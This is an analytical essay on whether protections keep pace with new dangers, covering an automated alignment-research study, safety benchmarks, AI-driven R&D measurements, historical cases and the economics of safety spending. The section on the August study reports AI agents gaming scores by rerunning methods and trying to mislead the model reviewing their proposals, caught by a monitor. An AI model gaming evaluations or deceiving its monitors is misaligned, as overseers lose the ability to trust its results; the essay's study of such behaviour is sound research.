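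A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, making unsupported claims, helping with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

For each failure, the work went through a cycle:

1. Four AI agents surveyed the existing research.
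2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected banned shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it, and they tried again, for up to 48 hours.

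The researchers scored each training method by what share of the gap to a perfect result it closed. If a model behaved honestly in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores so that a method got zero if even one test showed no improvement.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When an agent had only one test to improve, its gains didn't carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

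To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities.

The contest favored the agents, because the people had to submit their ideas without trying them, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. The best of 150 scores also probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison, and suggest that AI could find promising methods for people to refine. The size of the AI's lead also depends on which human score it is compared with. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate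 alignment failures* reports an AI score of 85% and a human average of 20%, but also says that the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human idea. One of the six people working on deception must therefore have closed around two-thirds of the gap without running an experiment.

The agents' low cost is harder to dispute. Each cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, cost $1,200.

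Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and these did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is weaker evidence against human guidance than it seems, because all the agents began by reading published human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. The agents were very good at adapting known methods, but we can't tell from the study how they would do on a failure that nobody had written about.

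### What the checks could miss

The fixes may have reduced the models' general abilities, but the study was too small to measure the loss. Its check on general abilities rejected a method only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures. For five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, which a company would notice in its chatbot. Any one of the ten drops could be chance, but all ten together are harder to dismiss, even though several of the experiments shared a starting model and so weren't independent.

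The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents tended to write down what they were doing as they reasoned. It warns that future models might not do this.

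Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, by having a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve Opus's score on the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure. In the main study, that audit had served as an independent check. The result would be more convincing if it held up on a test that Sonnet 5 hadn't worked on.

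All of this evidence concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure, so we can infer little from it about research that people can judge only by arguing. Research on measurable failures will also vary in speed. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will keep improving but more slowly than capability research, which gets feedback more easily.

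### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve when nobody has done any safety research. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, for dozens of models, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety tests. The more capable models did better on many of the safety tests. One of these tests consists of questions people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, so a model that knows more has an advantage. A company could present such a gain as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

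Some safety tests didn't follow this pattern. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

If a safety score rises whenever capability does, it can't be used to tell whether safety research is keeping pace, and scarce safety researchers shouldn't spend their time on problems that go away as models improve. This is true even though a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer, whatever the reason. A hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions benefits whether or not the improvement came from a safety team. The correlation between safety scores and capability may also be partly due to companies putting more safety training into their most capable models, but the scores would still be a poor measure of whether safety research is keeping pace.

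Later tests try to measure safety separately from capability. MASK, published in 2025 by Ren and another group of colleagues, tests honesty by first establishing what a model believes and then giving it a reason to say something else, so a model that is sincerely mistaken doesn't count as lying. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

MASK was one of the tests the agents worked on in the August study. The study compared each model before and after training that wasn't meant to add general ability, so rising capability is a poor explanation for its results. That explanation is harder to rule out when comparing a company's new model with last year's.

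### How far capability research has been automated

Most of what outsiders know about automated capability research comes from the companies doing it. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every human working day, and the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

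These numbers measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much faster its research goes, and an agent can spend a working day on something useless. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. Each OpenAI researcher was running more experiments than ever before, but researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the individual measures suggest, and says it can't assume that safety research will keep pace.

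Anthropic uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task by itself. At AL4, AI completes most of the task from a brief request and people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic used AI to help rate the work and acknowledges the risk in doing so.

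People can misjudge how much AI helps them even when they have no reason to exaggerate. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to want outside measurements.

CORE-Bench, an outside test from researchers at Princeton University, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a necessary research skill, but in this test someone else has already chosen the question and found an answer. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from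 the American think tank IFP, similarly finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less evidence about how far automation will speed up capabilities.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a small piece of evidence on which kind of research is further along in being automated. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for all AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research.

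Suppose AI-driven research used 20 of every 100 units of computing. Safety work would account for 2.4 of those 20 units and 6 of the full 100, so 40% of safety computing would be AI-driven. For everything else, the figure would be 17.6 out of 94, or about 19%. The ratio would be roughly two to one whatever number replaced 20. By this measure, Anthropic had automated its safety research further than its other research.

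People who think safety work is harder to automate would predict the opposite, but the evidence is thin. It covers one week at one company, and computing power is a poor measure of results. Much of the other 94 units may also have gone to large training runs that people started, which would make capability research look less automated than its researchers' daily work is.

METR looked at Anthropic's research from the inside. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. In that report, METR could state its main conclusions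 about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other companies speed up their own AI development.

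## What decided the order in these cases

The table pairs one danger with one protection in each of the seven cases and shows which of the two reached each date first. The protection is inspection for nuclear weapons and the new refrigerants for harmful chemicals. Choosing other protections, such as warhead locks or solar panels, would produce different rows.

| Danger and protection | Shown to be possible | Demonstrated | Usable as a tool | In wide use | Protection lag |
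|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and inspection | Danger | Danger | Danger | Protection | 25 years from the first bomb, negative for most countries |
| CFCs and new refrigerants | Danger | Danger | Danger | Danger | Up to 23 years from the 1974 warning |
| Quantum code-breaking and new encryption | Protection | Protection | Protection | Neither yet | −6 to 14 years if the machine arrives between 2030 and 2040, before adding stored secrets |
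| Viruses from mail-order DNA and screening | Unclear | Danger | Danger, for experts | Neither yet | 24 years so far |
| AI that finds software flaws and the patches for them | Together | Together | Protection, by months | Unclear | −3.5 to 5.5 months in the worked example |
| Deepfakes and signed recordings | Protection | Protection | Protection, until 2011 | Danger | Almost 9 years so far |
| Automated capability research and automated safety research | Together | Together | Unclear | Neither yet | Too early to say |

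The lag for CFCs starts at the first warning because there was no attacker. The 25-year lag for nuclear weapons starts when the first government got a bomb, and most governments never got one.

An early lead is a surprisingly poor predictor of whether the protection or the danger comes first on the last date. Engineers could sign photographs long before anyone could swap faces convincingly, but fakes spread before signed photographs did. The nuclear bomb was ahead of inspections on the first three dates, but inspectors reached most countries before the bomb did.

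The lag is rollout time minus head start. Some causes mainly affect how early a protection starts, and others affect how quickly people finish installing it. A protection can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Getting started early

If a danger and its protection need the same technical ingredients, neither should get far ahead of the other. AI for finding software flaws is a good example, because the same model finds the same kinds of flaw for whoever runs it. The mathematician John von Neumann thought such overlap was nearly universal. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which he argued that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that even military secrecy kept dangerous science apart from the rest for only perhaps half a decade.

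Warhead locks shared ingredients with the bomb, but engineers needed the bomb to design a lock, so the first lock came 15 years later. Quantum-resistant encryption had the advantage of separate ingredients, because its mathematics doesn't depend on quantum hardware. Cryptographers could develop it without waiting for physicists to build anything.

Encryption is also the best evidence that advance warning helps, since designers had thirty years between Shor's algorithm and the finished standards. The best counterexample is CFCs. Chemists warned about them in 1974, but manufacturers dropped their research on substitutes around 1981. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, treats knowing about a risk and being able to control it as separate conditions, which explains the difference well. The chemists knew about the risk but couldn't make anyone stop producing CFCs. With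 gene splicing, the people who saw the risk also ran the laboratories, so they could pause the work themselves.

A visible crisis seems to move people more than a theoretical warning does. Clancy notes that American funding for infectious disease research rose sharply in the 1980s in response to AIDS, and that about 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 were about COVID-19. The ozone hole had a similar effect on CFC regulation.

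Some forecasters expect the danger from engineered pandemics to peak and then decline. Clancy used specialists' answers in a forecasting tournament to estimate the annual chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, assuming AI hasn't transformed society by then. The estimate is 0.41% a year between 2030 and 2050, then 0.13% a year for the rest of the century. For generalists with good forecasting records, it falls only from 0.06% to 0.05%. We can't tell how much of either decline the forecasters attribute to better protection. Protection developed during a pandemic can still save many lives, as the COVID-19 vaccines did, but it comes too late for the first victims.

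Encryption also fits the third explanation, that protection comes sooner when people can easily check whether it works. People compete publicly to break each encryption scheme. But deepfake detection has also had public contests with clear scores, and detectors still do badly on fakes from new generators. Easy checking helps protection arrive sooner only if the test resembles the later attack. The same problem could affect automated safety research, where the evidence so far concerns failures that somebody already knows how to score.

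### Finishing the job

Protection should reach people faster when fewer parties have to act. Gene splicing in the 1970s fits, because one funding agency could impose rules on most of the American laboratories. Warhead locks are again an exception. The American government owned every weapon and could order locks for them all, but it didn't fit the first until 1962. The ozone treaty is the opposite exception, since it needed dozens of governments to act and still cut CFC production by more than 80% within a decade.

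How much holdouts can undermine everyone else's efforts probably matters more than the number of parties. If one country keeps making CFCs, that doesn't undo the cuts other countries have made, but a DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders undoes some of the other suppliers' work.

The time needed to build and install a protection explains the timing of vaccines well, since Moderna's took far longer to test than to design. It doesn't explain the delay in DNA screening, because screening software needs no clinical trial or new factory. Large suppliers had agreed on common rules by 2009, but seventeen years later screening still isn't in wide use, largely because the companies that screen have to pay for it.

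The last explanation is how fast the danger spreads. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because their material is scarce, which gave governments time to set up inspections. Deepfakes spread quickly through a free app, and no protection kept up. CFCs don't fit this explanation, because they spread for more than forty years before anyone warned about them, so nobody knew to use that time to prepare.

Of the six factors, speed of spread still seems the most useful for predicting the last date. It is the only one that easily explains both reversals in the table, where inspection overtook the bomb and fakes overtook signed photographs. Separate ingredients and advance warning seem to matter more for the earlier dates.

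### When both sides spend more

AI will let attackers and defenders do more of what they already do, but the two increases may not cancel out.

If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the offence-defence balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, although many writers treat it as fixed, which would mean that $6 million is just enough to overcome a $2 million defence. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because the attacker can walk round it. Extending the wall along the whole border doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as valuable.

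They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program contains N flaws, attackers find A of them, and defenders find D. If the two sides search independently, and neither finds more than N, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is

A × (N − D)/N

The fraction is the chance that defenders have missed a given flaw. The table is for a program with 100 flaws, where defenders and attackers find the same number. The middle column uses the unchanged formula, which counts a flaw as fixed once defenders find it. The last column shows the result if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them.

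| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so most of what attackers find is still unrepaired. Later, defenders have found so many that attackers have trouble finding new ones.

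If there are N flaws and defenders repair a share r of those they find, the number attackers can use starts to fall once each side has found N/(2r) flaws. This can happen before all the flaws are found only if r is more than a half. By November 2026 maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If r stayed at 12%, attackers could still use 88 of every 100 flaws even after defenders had found them all. Many of those reports were recent, so the eventual share should be higher, but it would have to rise above a half before better searching favoured defenders.

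Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the period and that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If the two sides instead use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better because fewer flaws are known only to attackers.

### Where the later advantage to defenders fails

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern, in which extra spending favours attack at first and defence later:

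1. Local superiority: a full defence at any one point stops an attack there.
2. Saturation: with enough spending, defenders can fully defend every point.
3. Gaps: with less spending, they leave at least one point that attackers can exploit.
4. Aggregation: the whole attack fails if every point holds, and achieves something if even one point gives way.

The pattern could appear without some of these conditions, but they are a useful checklist. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the saturation condition. Suppose every interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile. If one side fires 10 missiles and the other fires 10 interceptors, about two missiles get through. If each side fires 100, about 20 get through. Defenders could avoid this only by launching so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way.

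Having a better AI model than the attacker may not be enough to defend against biological threats. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a toxin designed with one AI model, where even a better model might not easily find a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

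Deepfakes pose a different problem because each new generator adds another point to defend. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, examine how such growth affects defence against attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They prove that defenders will eventually close every attack in a fixed, finite set if each open attack always has some minimum chance of discovery in the next round of testing, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them.

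"Eventually" can be a long time. If there are N possible attacks and each has at least a chance e of discovery per round, defenders can be 95% sure of having closed them all after

ln(N/0.05)/e

rounds. For 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance, that is 991 rounds, or about 19 years of weekly testing. Raising the chance to 10% cuts it to 100 rounds, a little under two years.

If new attacks keep appearing, defenders can eventually stop each one without ever having stopped them all. Suppose a new kind of fake appears every month and it takes a month to build a detector for it. Each kind eventually becomes detectable, but at any given time there is one that isn't yet. Majumdar and Chavan therefore warn against treating eventual protection from each attack as evidence that a system is safe today.

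Another difficulty is that many defenders don't spend more. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept the scaling argument for companies like Google but think it applies to few others. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many firms have gotten away with this because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes attacks cheap, those firms become worth attacking, and they will probably invest more only after an attack.

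Asking whether AI favours attackers or defenders in general is therefore not very helpful. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that one AI system can favour attackers in one use and defenders in another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use the term "offense-defense balance" for several things, including the damage attacks do and the amount each side spends. Defenders need to know what would improve their position, whichever side has the advantage.

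### When small groups catch up with large ones

Clancy is more optimistic, arguing that most people don't want to cause mass harm, so those who do tend to be in small groups. New technology is expensive, so large organisations get it first. The atomic bomb project at its peak used about one five-hundredth of American GDP, and no private group has ever built a nuclear weapon. If society's defenders are large organisations and its attackers are small groups, the defenders can use newer technology than the attackers.

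The model behind this is simple. Let A be the number of technological capabilities available to large organisations this year, and suppose the number grows at a rate g per year. Small groups get each capability T years later, so they have A/(1 + g)^T. A share s of capabilities is protective and a share o is offensive. If large organisations use only the protective ones and small groups supply all the attacks, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities in use is

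sA / (oA/(1 + g)^T) = (s/o)(1 + g)^T

Faster science raises this ratio, because T years of delay then put small groups further behind.

Now suppose AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. They have their original A/(1 + g)^T plus x times the rest. Dividing everything by A gives a new ratio of

(s/o) / ((1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x)

The version printed in Clancy's appendix has 1 as the last term where this one has x. That looks like a misprint, because when x is zero, AI has changed nothing and the formula should give the original ratio. It does with x as the last term, but not with 1.

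One example assumes equal shares of protective and offensive capabilities (s = o) and T = 20 years. The 20 years is Clancy's estimate of the usual gap between a scientific discovery and the technology based on it. Nobody has measured how far small groups trail large ones.

| Share of missing capabilities that AI supplies (x) | Ratio if g is 3% | Ratio if g is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 6.73 |
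| 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 3% growth, AI that supplies half the missing capabilities cuts the ratio from 1.81 to 1.29, which removes nearly two-thirds of the defenders' advantage. Faster science raises the ratio, but however large g becomes, the ratio can't exceed (s/o)/x, which is 2 when x is a half and the shares are equal. Clancy is right that faster science still helps as long as x is below 1, but it helps much less once AI has spread.

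### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is large attackers. Governments built nuclear weapons and the Soviet biological weapons, and large companies made the CFCs. The first quantum computer able to break encryption will probably belong to a government or a large company. Clancy's assumption fits deepfakes, mail-order DNA and much of computer crime, but these make up less than half of the cases.

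The model also counts a protective capability as working from the day a large organisation could have it. It leaves out rollout, so a vaccine design counts for as much as a vaccinated population. Including rollout would shorten the defenders' lead, because installation would use up some of the 20 years.

A ratio also doesn't show whether each danger has a matching protection. A country with 181 protective capabilities against 100 offensive ones could still have nothing to stop one of the 100. Both numbers also grow. At 3% a year, they double in about 23 years, so people would face twice as many dangers while the ratio stayed the same.

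Finally, s and o are constants, so protective and offensive capabilities always grow at the same rate. The think tank IFP notes that no law of computer science or economics guarantees this. If AI improved attackers' tools faster than defenders', s/o would fall, and a longer delay for small groups might not make up for it.

### How much seven cases can show

Seven cases are too few to separate six explanations. If each explanation either applies to a case or doesn't, there are 64 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Encryption had separate ingredients, a long warning and a good public test, so we can't tell which of the three gave it the head start. The cases also aren't fully independent, since the ones on software flaws and automated research both depend on the same few companies' models.

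Pairing a danger with a different protection can also change the result. If we paired nuclear weapons with warhead locks rather than inspection, the case would be about a government that failed to protect its own weapons for 17 years. If we paired gene technology with the Asilomar rules rather than DNA screening, the response would look like one of the quickest in the table.

Four of the seven protections have clearly come late, counting nuclear weapons from the first bomb, and the other three are still undecided. If protection came late half the time, four late cases in a row would happen one time in sixteen. That isn't very strong evidence even for a random sample, and this sample isn't random. People write histories of dangers that hurt someone or nearly did. A protection that arrived early enough to prevent any trouble leaves much less to write about, so well-known cases probably exaggerate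 how often protection is late.

The counterexamples are more reliable than the general pattern. The CFC case shows that a warning doesn't always bring protection in time, even if it is unrepresentative. To estimate how often protection comes late, someone would need to list dangers before knowing how they turned out, then wait to see when protection arrived for each.

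## Who pays for protection

A DNA supplier that screens its orders pays for checks that mostly protect strangers. Many protections have the same problem, including some that cost far less than the harm they would prevent.

### A good tool that nobody buys

Suppose a security tool costs a clinic $10 and saves it $6. The tool also saves other people $50, because attackers often use one hacked computer to reach the next. It prevents $56 of harm for $10, so it is well worth building, but the clinic doesn't buy it because it would lose $4.

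Economists call the 50 an externality, meaning an effect on people who aren't part of the deal. Those people could pay the clinic 5 to buy the tool and be 45 better off. But if there are a thousand of them, each saves only 0.05 and would rather let somebody else organise the payment. A government could solve the problem with a subsidy of a little more than 4.

A different tool that costs 10, saves its buyer 12 and does nothing for anyone else would sell easily, although it prevents about a fifth as much harm. Sales depend on how much of the benefit the buyer gets.

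Companies buy backups and fraud detection for themselves because they bear most of the loss when these fail. Screening DNA orders, testing sewage for viruses and checking an AI model for dangerous abilities mostly help other people. Software patches and vaccines help both the people who use them and others. Markets should supply the first group sooner, provided the buyers have the money and know they are at risk.

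### Danger as a by-product

AI developers train models to write code because programmers pay for it. A model that writes code well can usually find flaws in it too, so attackers pay only to run the model, and nobody has to fund the development of a separate attack tool.

Defenders get the same model as a by-product, but it needs a lot of further work before it can protect a hospital. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) says that engineers have to adapt the model to the hospital's routines and test it on a copy of the hospital's systems, and that the hospital needs staff who can supervise it. The testing is hard to skip. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and grounded flights around the world. Attackers have much less to lose if their software crashes a target.

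General spending on AI therefore pays for most of what an attacker needs and a smaller part of what a defender needs.

### What the spending figures count

Stanford University's AI Index counted about $252 billion of corporate investment in AI worldwide in 2024, and investment has grown a lot since. The figure includes mergers and share sales, some of which only change who owns a company. It leaves out what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres.

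Philanthropic grants for AI safety research came to around $100 million in 2024, by rough tallies. That makes the ratio more than 2,000 to one, but the comparison is unfair because the smaller figure excludes spending by governments and by AI companies' own safety teams. At Anthropic, safety work took about 6% of research computing in the one week measured. The ratio inside the industry would be much less extreme if other companies were similar, but there is no good evidence that they are.

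Spending on defence is even harder to add up. One American programme, UPGRADE, is spending more than $40 million to develop tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. That is about $7,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, and it doesn't cover installing the tools.

To determine whether protection is underfunded, someone has to estimate what more money would achieve. A lopsided spending ratio isn't enough evidence, since most people reasonably spend far more on houses than on locks.

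### How much would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) bases an estimate on the value American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

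In the main case, there is a one-time danger after ten years, with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

These numbers depend heavily on the inputs. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

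The zeros have a simple explanation. Spending anything is worthwhile roughly when

ξ × T × W > 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the product of the three is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Nobody has measured ξ, and Jones's value of 0.5 is a guess.

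The model also assumes a single decision-maker who pays all the costs and gets all the benefits. The result changes if the world is split into ten equal countries that each count only their own citizens' lives. A country acting alone has a tenth of the money, so it can remove much less of the risk, and its product falls well below 1. As a result, the countries face the clinic's problem on a larger scale. Each spends nothing, although all ten would be better off if each spent 15.8%.

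Jones says the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Shulman and Thornley conclude in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appeal to the distant future.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

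Perhaps people will pay more for protection as they get richer. A poor family may reasonably accept a dangerous stove that a rich one would replace. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this idea to technologies that could end civilisation.

In their model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. They choose to consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe in a given year is proportional to

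A^α × x^β

where α sets how fast technology raises the risk and β sets how strongly restraint lowers it. The table shows what happens when technology becomes eight times as advanced, with α = 1 and β = 2. It uses a standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and it treats the value people place on surviving as fixed.

| | Before | After, with no safety spending | After, with the best safety spending |
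|---|---|---|---|
| Share consumed | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Consumption | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Yearly risk | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |

People in the last column give up three-quarters of what they could consume. They are still twice as rich as before, and half as likely to die in a catastrophe each year. Over time, the risk rises while people are too poor to care much about it and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth can make people safer in the long run because they reach the safe period sooner.

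An earlier draft tied the risk to consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology probably drives the worst risks, according to a summary of Thorstad's paper. The newer model answers that objection by tying the risk to technology, but it still assumes that somebody chooses x well for everyone. Carl Shulman, quoted in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, complained that the draft treated safety policy as one decision by the whole world. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise note that the falling part of the curve may never come if people can't coordinate, or if an AI system's goals become fixed before people recognise the risk.

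Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, and give an example. Suppose protection improves on its own timetable, so that the risk in year t is

(1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

where k is how fast dangerous technology advances. If k is 0.5, the risks of all future years add up to a finite total, and civilisation may survive. If k is 1.5, the total grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Speeding up the dangerous side alone is enough to switch from one to the other.

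Their conclusion is also weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. This matters for AI because a training run could go wrong before it has made anyone richer. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technology, but it doesn't address how a government could get ten countries to pay for protection.

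### Why research follows the bigger market

Money also affects what researchers work on. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with a clean technology and a dirty one. Researchers choose the technology in which a better machine would earn more, which depends on prices, market size and how advanced each technology already is. If the two are good substitutes, research goes to whichever is ahead, and the gap widens.

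Suppose the dirty technology is at 100, the clean one is at 50, and whichever gets the research improves by 10% a year. A subsidy that moves all the research to the clean technology puts it ahead in 8 years. Companies then prefer clean research without the subsidy, so it can stop. If the government waits 5 years to start, the dirty technology reaches 161 and the subsidy has to last 13 years.

The result depends on how readily buyers switch. The model measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage rise in clean purchases relative to dirty ones when their relative price falls by 1%. A temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if the elasticity is at least

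1/(1 − α)

and the environment starts in good enough condition. Here α is the share of production that comes from machines and has nothing to do with the α in the previous model. If it is a third, the threshold is 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, the government has to keep intervening permanently, because cleaner technology makes the economy richer and a richer economy also buys more of the dirty product. Below 1, people need both products, and the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growing.

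Solar power and new refrigerants fit the hopeful case fairly well because they replace the harmful product. A deepfake detector doesn't replace a video generator, and nobody uses less AI because they bought a detector. A temporary grant could still pay to invent the detector, but somebody would have to keep paying to update and run it.

AI also strains the assumption that progress in one technology doesn't help the other. Better coal plants don't improve solar panels, but a better general-purpose model improves both attack and defence. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2023) shows that a policy's effect depends on this shared knowledge as well as on how easily one technology can replace the other. Shared progress should keep defensive tools from falling as far behind as solar power did, but some of the money spent on defence will also end up helping attackers.

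Medicine provides some evidence that markets neglect prevention even when it is good value. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) compares 71 medical technologies and finds that a dollar spent on prevention bought about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on cures. But companies selling cures charged about 170% above production cost, compared with 46% for companies in prevention. Acemoglu estimates that the best ratio of curative to preventive technology would be less than half the ratio markets produce. He acknowledges that this estimate is rough, partly because large companies are difficult to sort into "prevention" and "cure".

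Patents add to the problem. If a patent lasts 20 years and testing takes 3, the company has 17 years of protected sales. A drug that prevents cancer might need 15 years of testing, which leaves 5. Acemoglu cites a study by Budish, Roin and Williams that found cancer research tilted strongly towards late-stage treatment for this reason.

### What markets do well

Still, markets often supply protection quickly once the harm is visible and somebody can charge for preventing it. American shoppers had turned against CFC spray cans before the government banned them. After the Dust Bowl ruined farmland in the American Midwest in the 1930s, inventors focused more on the crops that had suffered most, and more recently they have done the same for crops exposed to extreme heat. In a study of pharmaceuticals that Acemoglu co-wrote, a 1% larger market was associated with 4% more new drugs.

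Insurers can have a financial reason to prevent losses scattered across many customers, because they pay the claims. In the 1890s, American fire insurers began funding tests of electrical equipment at a laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. After claims for ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) rose sharply around 2020, many insurers stopped covering companies that let staff log in with only a password.

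Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses. Insurers learned about electrical fires from thousands of them, but they can't learn about catastrophes that way. A market that waits for visible harm also supplies protection late, almost by definition, which is tolerable for fires but much worse for a pandemic.

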